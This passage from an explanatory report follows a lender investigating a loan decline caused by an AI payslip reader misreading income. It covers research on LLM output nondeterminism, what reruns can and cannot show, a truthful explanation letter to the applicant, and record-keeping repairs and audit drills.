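The lender can do little about the missing review now. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace, and that signing a record today does not prove what it contained earlier. The lender deleted its detailed fault logs after 60 days, so it can no longer check whether the officer's program failed to send the event. If an officer now remembers the case, the lender should file that as a statement made in October, not as the missing record.

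### Why the same request can produce a different answer

The lender might try to determine the cause by resending the stored prompt to the model. This requires the complete request, which many trace formats don't store. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined five formats and found that none kept enough to resend an agent's requests word for word.

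Even an identical request can produce a different reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always chose the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

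The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The reply to the lender therefore depended slightly on how busy the supplier was at 09:26. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies mostly use repeatable serving for debugging and verification.

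*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identified another hidden influence on outputs, the reuse of saved calculations. Servers often save their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The researchers ran 80 agent tasks twice in each of ten configurations, sending one request at a time to rule out the effect of load. Every token was the same in both runs without reuse, but 8.8 to 77.5 per cent of tasks went differently the second time when reuse was on. In control tests that restored the saved calculations to the same state, the outputs repeated exactly. That state is not part of the request, and a customer of a hosted model cannot restore it. The models were small, so the rates may not apply to the lender's supplier, but the payslip prompts all start with the same standing instructions, which makes them natural candidates for reuse.

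Many of these differences are harmless. In a related test on 500 maths problems, reuse changed the text of 45 per cent of the answers, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong, some in each direction. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. If the model was almost certain that the income began with a 1, rounding is an unlikely explanation for the error. The token probabilities would help determine whether rounding caused it, if the supplier returned them and the lender stored them.

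Some models' outputs vary much more than others'. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of repeated runs for the older GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, and 9 per cent for a small Llama model. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran financial tasks 16 times per condition. Two small models produced the same output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had a consistency of 12.5 per cent. They conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but they compared only five models, and Thinking Machines Lab made an even larger one fully repeatable by changing the serving software, so size alone cannot be the reason. Khatchadourian and Franco's method of comparing outputs is more useful to the lender than their conclusion, because one of its tests ignores wording and checks whether any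 number or cited source has changed. That test allows differences of up to 5 per cent, but the lender should require the exact income.

Agents can also vary in the steps they take to reach a decision. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common path, defined by the tool calls and their inputs and results. In one case, Claude's search terms for earlier fixes differed slightly between runs. One search found nothing and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases, yet all three runs ended with the same decision. A rerun that reaches the original decision may therefore have relied on different evidence.

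Databases and web pages can also change between runs, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, does not prevent this. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses stored responses. The lender needs a controlled replay because the bureau's file has changed since March. It must also decide in advance what to do if the agent makes a request that has no stored response, and stopping the replay is safer than inventing a response.

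A reliable account of a past decision does not require repeating it exactly. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose keeping the starting state, the path taken, the result of the final check and the state the process accepted. For the loan, the lender has all of these except the result of the officer's review.

### What a rerun says about the cause

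A rerun tests how the model behaves now. Its result can make an explanation more or less likely, but it is not grounds for rejecting an intact record of the model's output in March.

| Result of repeated reruns | What it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The new version always returns €1,400 | This input and this version are enough to cause the error | Whether the old version made the same error |
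| The new version always returns €4,100 | The error is rare, or conditions have changed | What was different on 14 March |
| The new version returns both figures | The reading of this payslip is unstable | Whether random choice of tokens or server conditions tipped it |
| The old version is right and the new one is wrong | The version change probably caused the error | Which part of the change was responsible |
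| Both versions are wrong | The payslip or the prompt is a likelier cause | Why other payslips were read correctly |

By October, the supplier has retired the old version but still offers `reader-5-0120`. The lender sends it the stored prompt 20 times and gets €1,400 in 17 replies and the correct figure, €4,100, in three. A single rerun would have had about a 15 per cent chance of returning the correct figure, which might have led a careless investigator to conclude that the log was wrong. Even 20 correct replies would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 14 per cent.

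The number of reruns also matters when the lender compares versions. In Khatchadourian's example, a system gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Three runs will all agree in 73 per cent of attempts, but eight runs will all agree in only 43 per cent. A version tested three times can therefore look more stable than an identical one tested eight times.

The lender cannot rerun the old version, but it can examine the replies that version gave. It finds 240 payslips with the same layout from before 12 March, all of which the old version read correctly. From 12 to 14 March, the new version misread nine of 31 such payslips, including the applicant's. The lender's own prompt, code and settings had not changed. This is much stronger evidence against the new version than the timing of one error, although only the supplier can say whether the fault lay in the weights, the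 image processing or something else.

All eight of the other misread payslips found in the search led to proposed declines, and officers corrected the income in seven of those cases. The income in this case was not corrected, which makes it more likely that nobody reviewed it. This isn't proof, because in the remaining case an officer reviewed the payslip and missed the error.

### What the lender can tell the applicant

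The applicant has a right to an explanation, and the records support a fairly complete one. A truthful letter could read:

> We declined your loan application on 14 March 2028. We have checked our records and found that we used the wrong income. Your payslip shows €4,100 a month, but the AI model that reads payslips returned €1,400, and our checks did not catch the mistake. With that figure, your credit score was 574, below our minimum of 620. With the correct income, the score is 651, and our software would not have proposed a decline. Our rules require a loan officer to review every decline, but we have no record of a review and cannot tell you whether one took place. The supplier of the AI model had changed it two days before the decision. We think this change caused the mistake, but we have not proved it. We are responsible for the decision and have withdrawn it. A named loan officer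 will assess your application again within five working days, using the correct income, and will explain the result. You can send us any new information before then.

The letter does not promise a loan, because the applicant's circumstances may have changed and a score above the minimum is not an approval. It also leaves out the 92 per cent, because that figure would make the records sound better than they are on the question the applicant is most likely to ask. The lender should not write that "an officer reviews every decline", because the applicant would think it described this case.

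### Repairs

The lender's most urgent task is to find other people affected. It should search for payslips with this layout from 12 March onwards, including those of accepted applicants, since a misreading can also make an income look too high. It should separately search for every decline without a review record. It can then make the following changes:

- The letter software refuses to send a decline until it finds a completed review for that application. This would have prevented the gap, whatever caused it.
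- The officer's program records when a case opens and when it closes. An opening without a closing would point to an interrupted review or a lost record.
- Software compares the daily numbers of proposed declines, reviews and letters. The lender then learns of a missing record while the fault logs still exist.
- The payslip service requests an exact model version and stops if the reply names another one.
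- The daily payslip test includes this layout. The test had passed on 12 and 13 March because none of its 200 payslips used it.
- A second program reads the income independently, and an officer resolves any difference.
- Someone receives an alert when officers correct several payslips with the same layout. Their seven corrections could have exposed the fault in March.

### Regular drills

The lender should test these repairs before another complaint arrives. Each month, it could draw five decisions at random, accepted as well as declined, with at least one more than seven months old. Staff who did not build the system would reconstruct each one without asking the engineers for help. They would have one working day per case for the lender's own records and 10 working days for the supplier's, the deadline in the example contract.

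A case passes if the staff can:

1. find every expected event or report exactly which one is missing;
2. match the log to a checkpoint held outside the lender;
3. open the payslip, credit file, prompt and reply, and confirm their hashes;
4. load the archived scoring model and get the original score;
5. give each rule a result of "complied", "violated" or "undecidable", with evidence;
6. name who acted and who authorised the action;
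7. draft an answer to the customer that contains no guesses.

An "undecidable" result for a compulsory rule is a failure of the records, even if the staff did everything right. The lender should count these failures separately from staff errors, because more training would not restore a missing field.

In one case each month, a colleague should also remove a record from a copy of the log without saying which. The staff pass if they notice the gap and state which questions they can no longer answer, and fail if they fill the gap by assuming that the usual steps took place.

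The choice of record affects whether missing tool calls are detected. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all of them from the records of 48 agent runs. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly because each had the same gap, and a format check accepted every record. Checking the records against a list of required calls revealed the deletion in only 24 runs. Comparing them with a separate record, made as each tool finished, revealed it in all 48. The same process produced both records, so an omission affecting both could still have gone undetected.

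The lender's list of the 12 expected events will reveal a missing review but not a missing retry, because most applications have no retry. The colleague should therefore sometimes remove the record of a second request to the bureau, which the staff can find only by checking the gateway's log or the bureau's. In other months, the lender can send an invented application through a test system with one program's logging switched off. The hash chain will be intact and the sequence numbers complete, as in the applicant's case.

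Drilling five cases a month covers 60 a year. If a fault affects 5 per cent of decisions, a year of drills has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected case, but if it affects 1 per cent, the chance is only 45 per cent. Software should therefore check every application each day for missing events, and the drills should test whether people can find the records, understand them and explain a decision in time. After a failed drill, the lender should assign the repair to a named person and repeat the same test once the repair is done.
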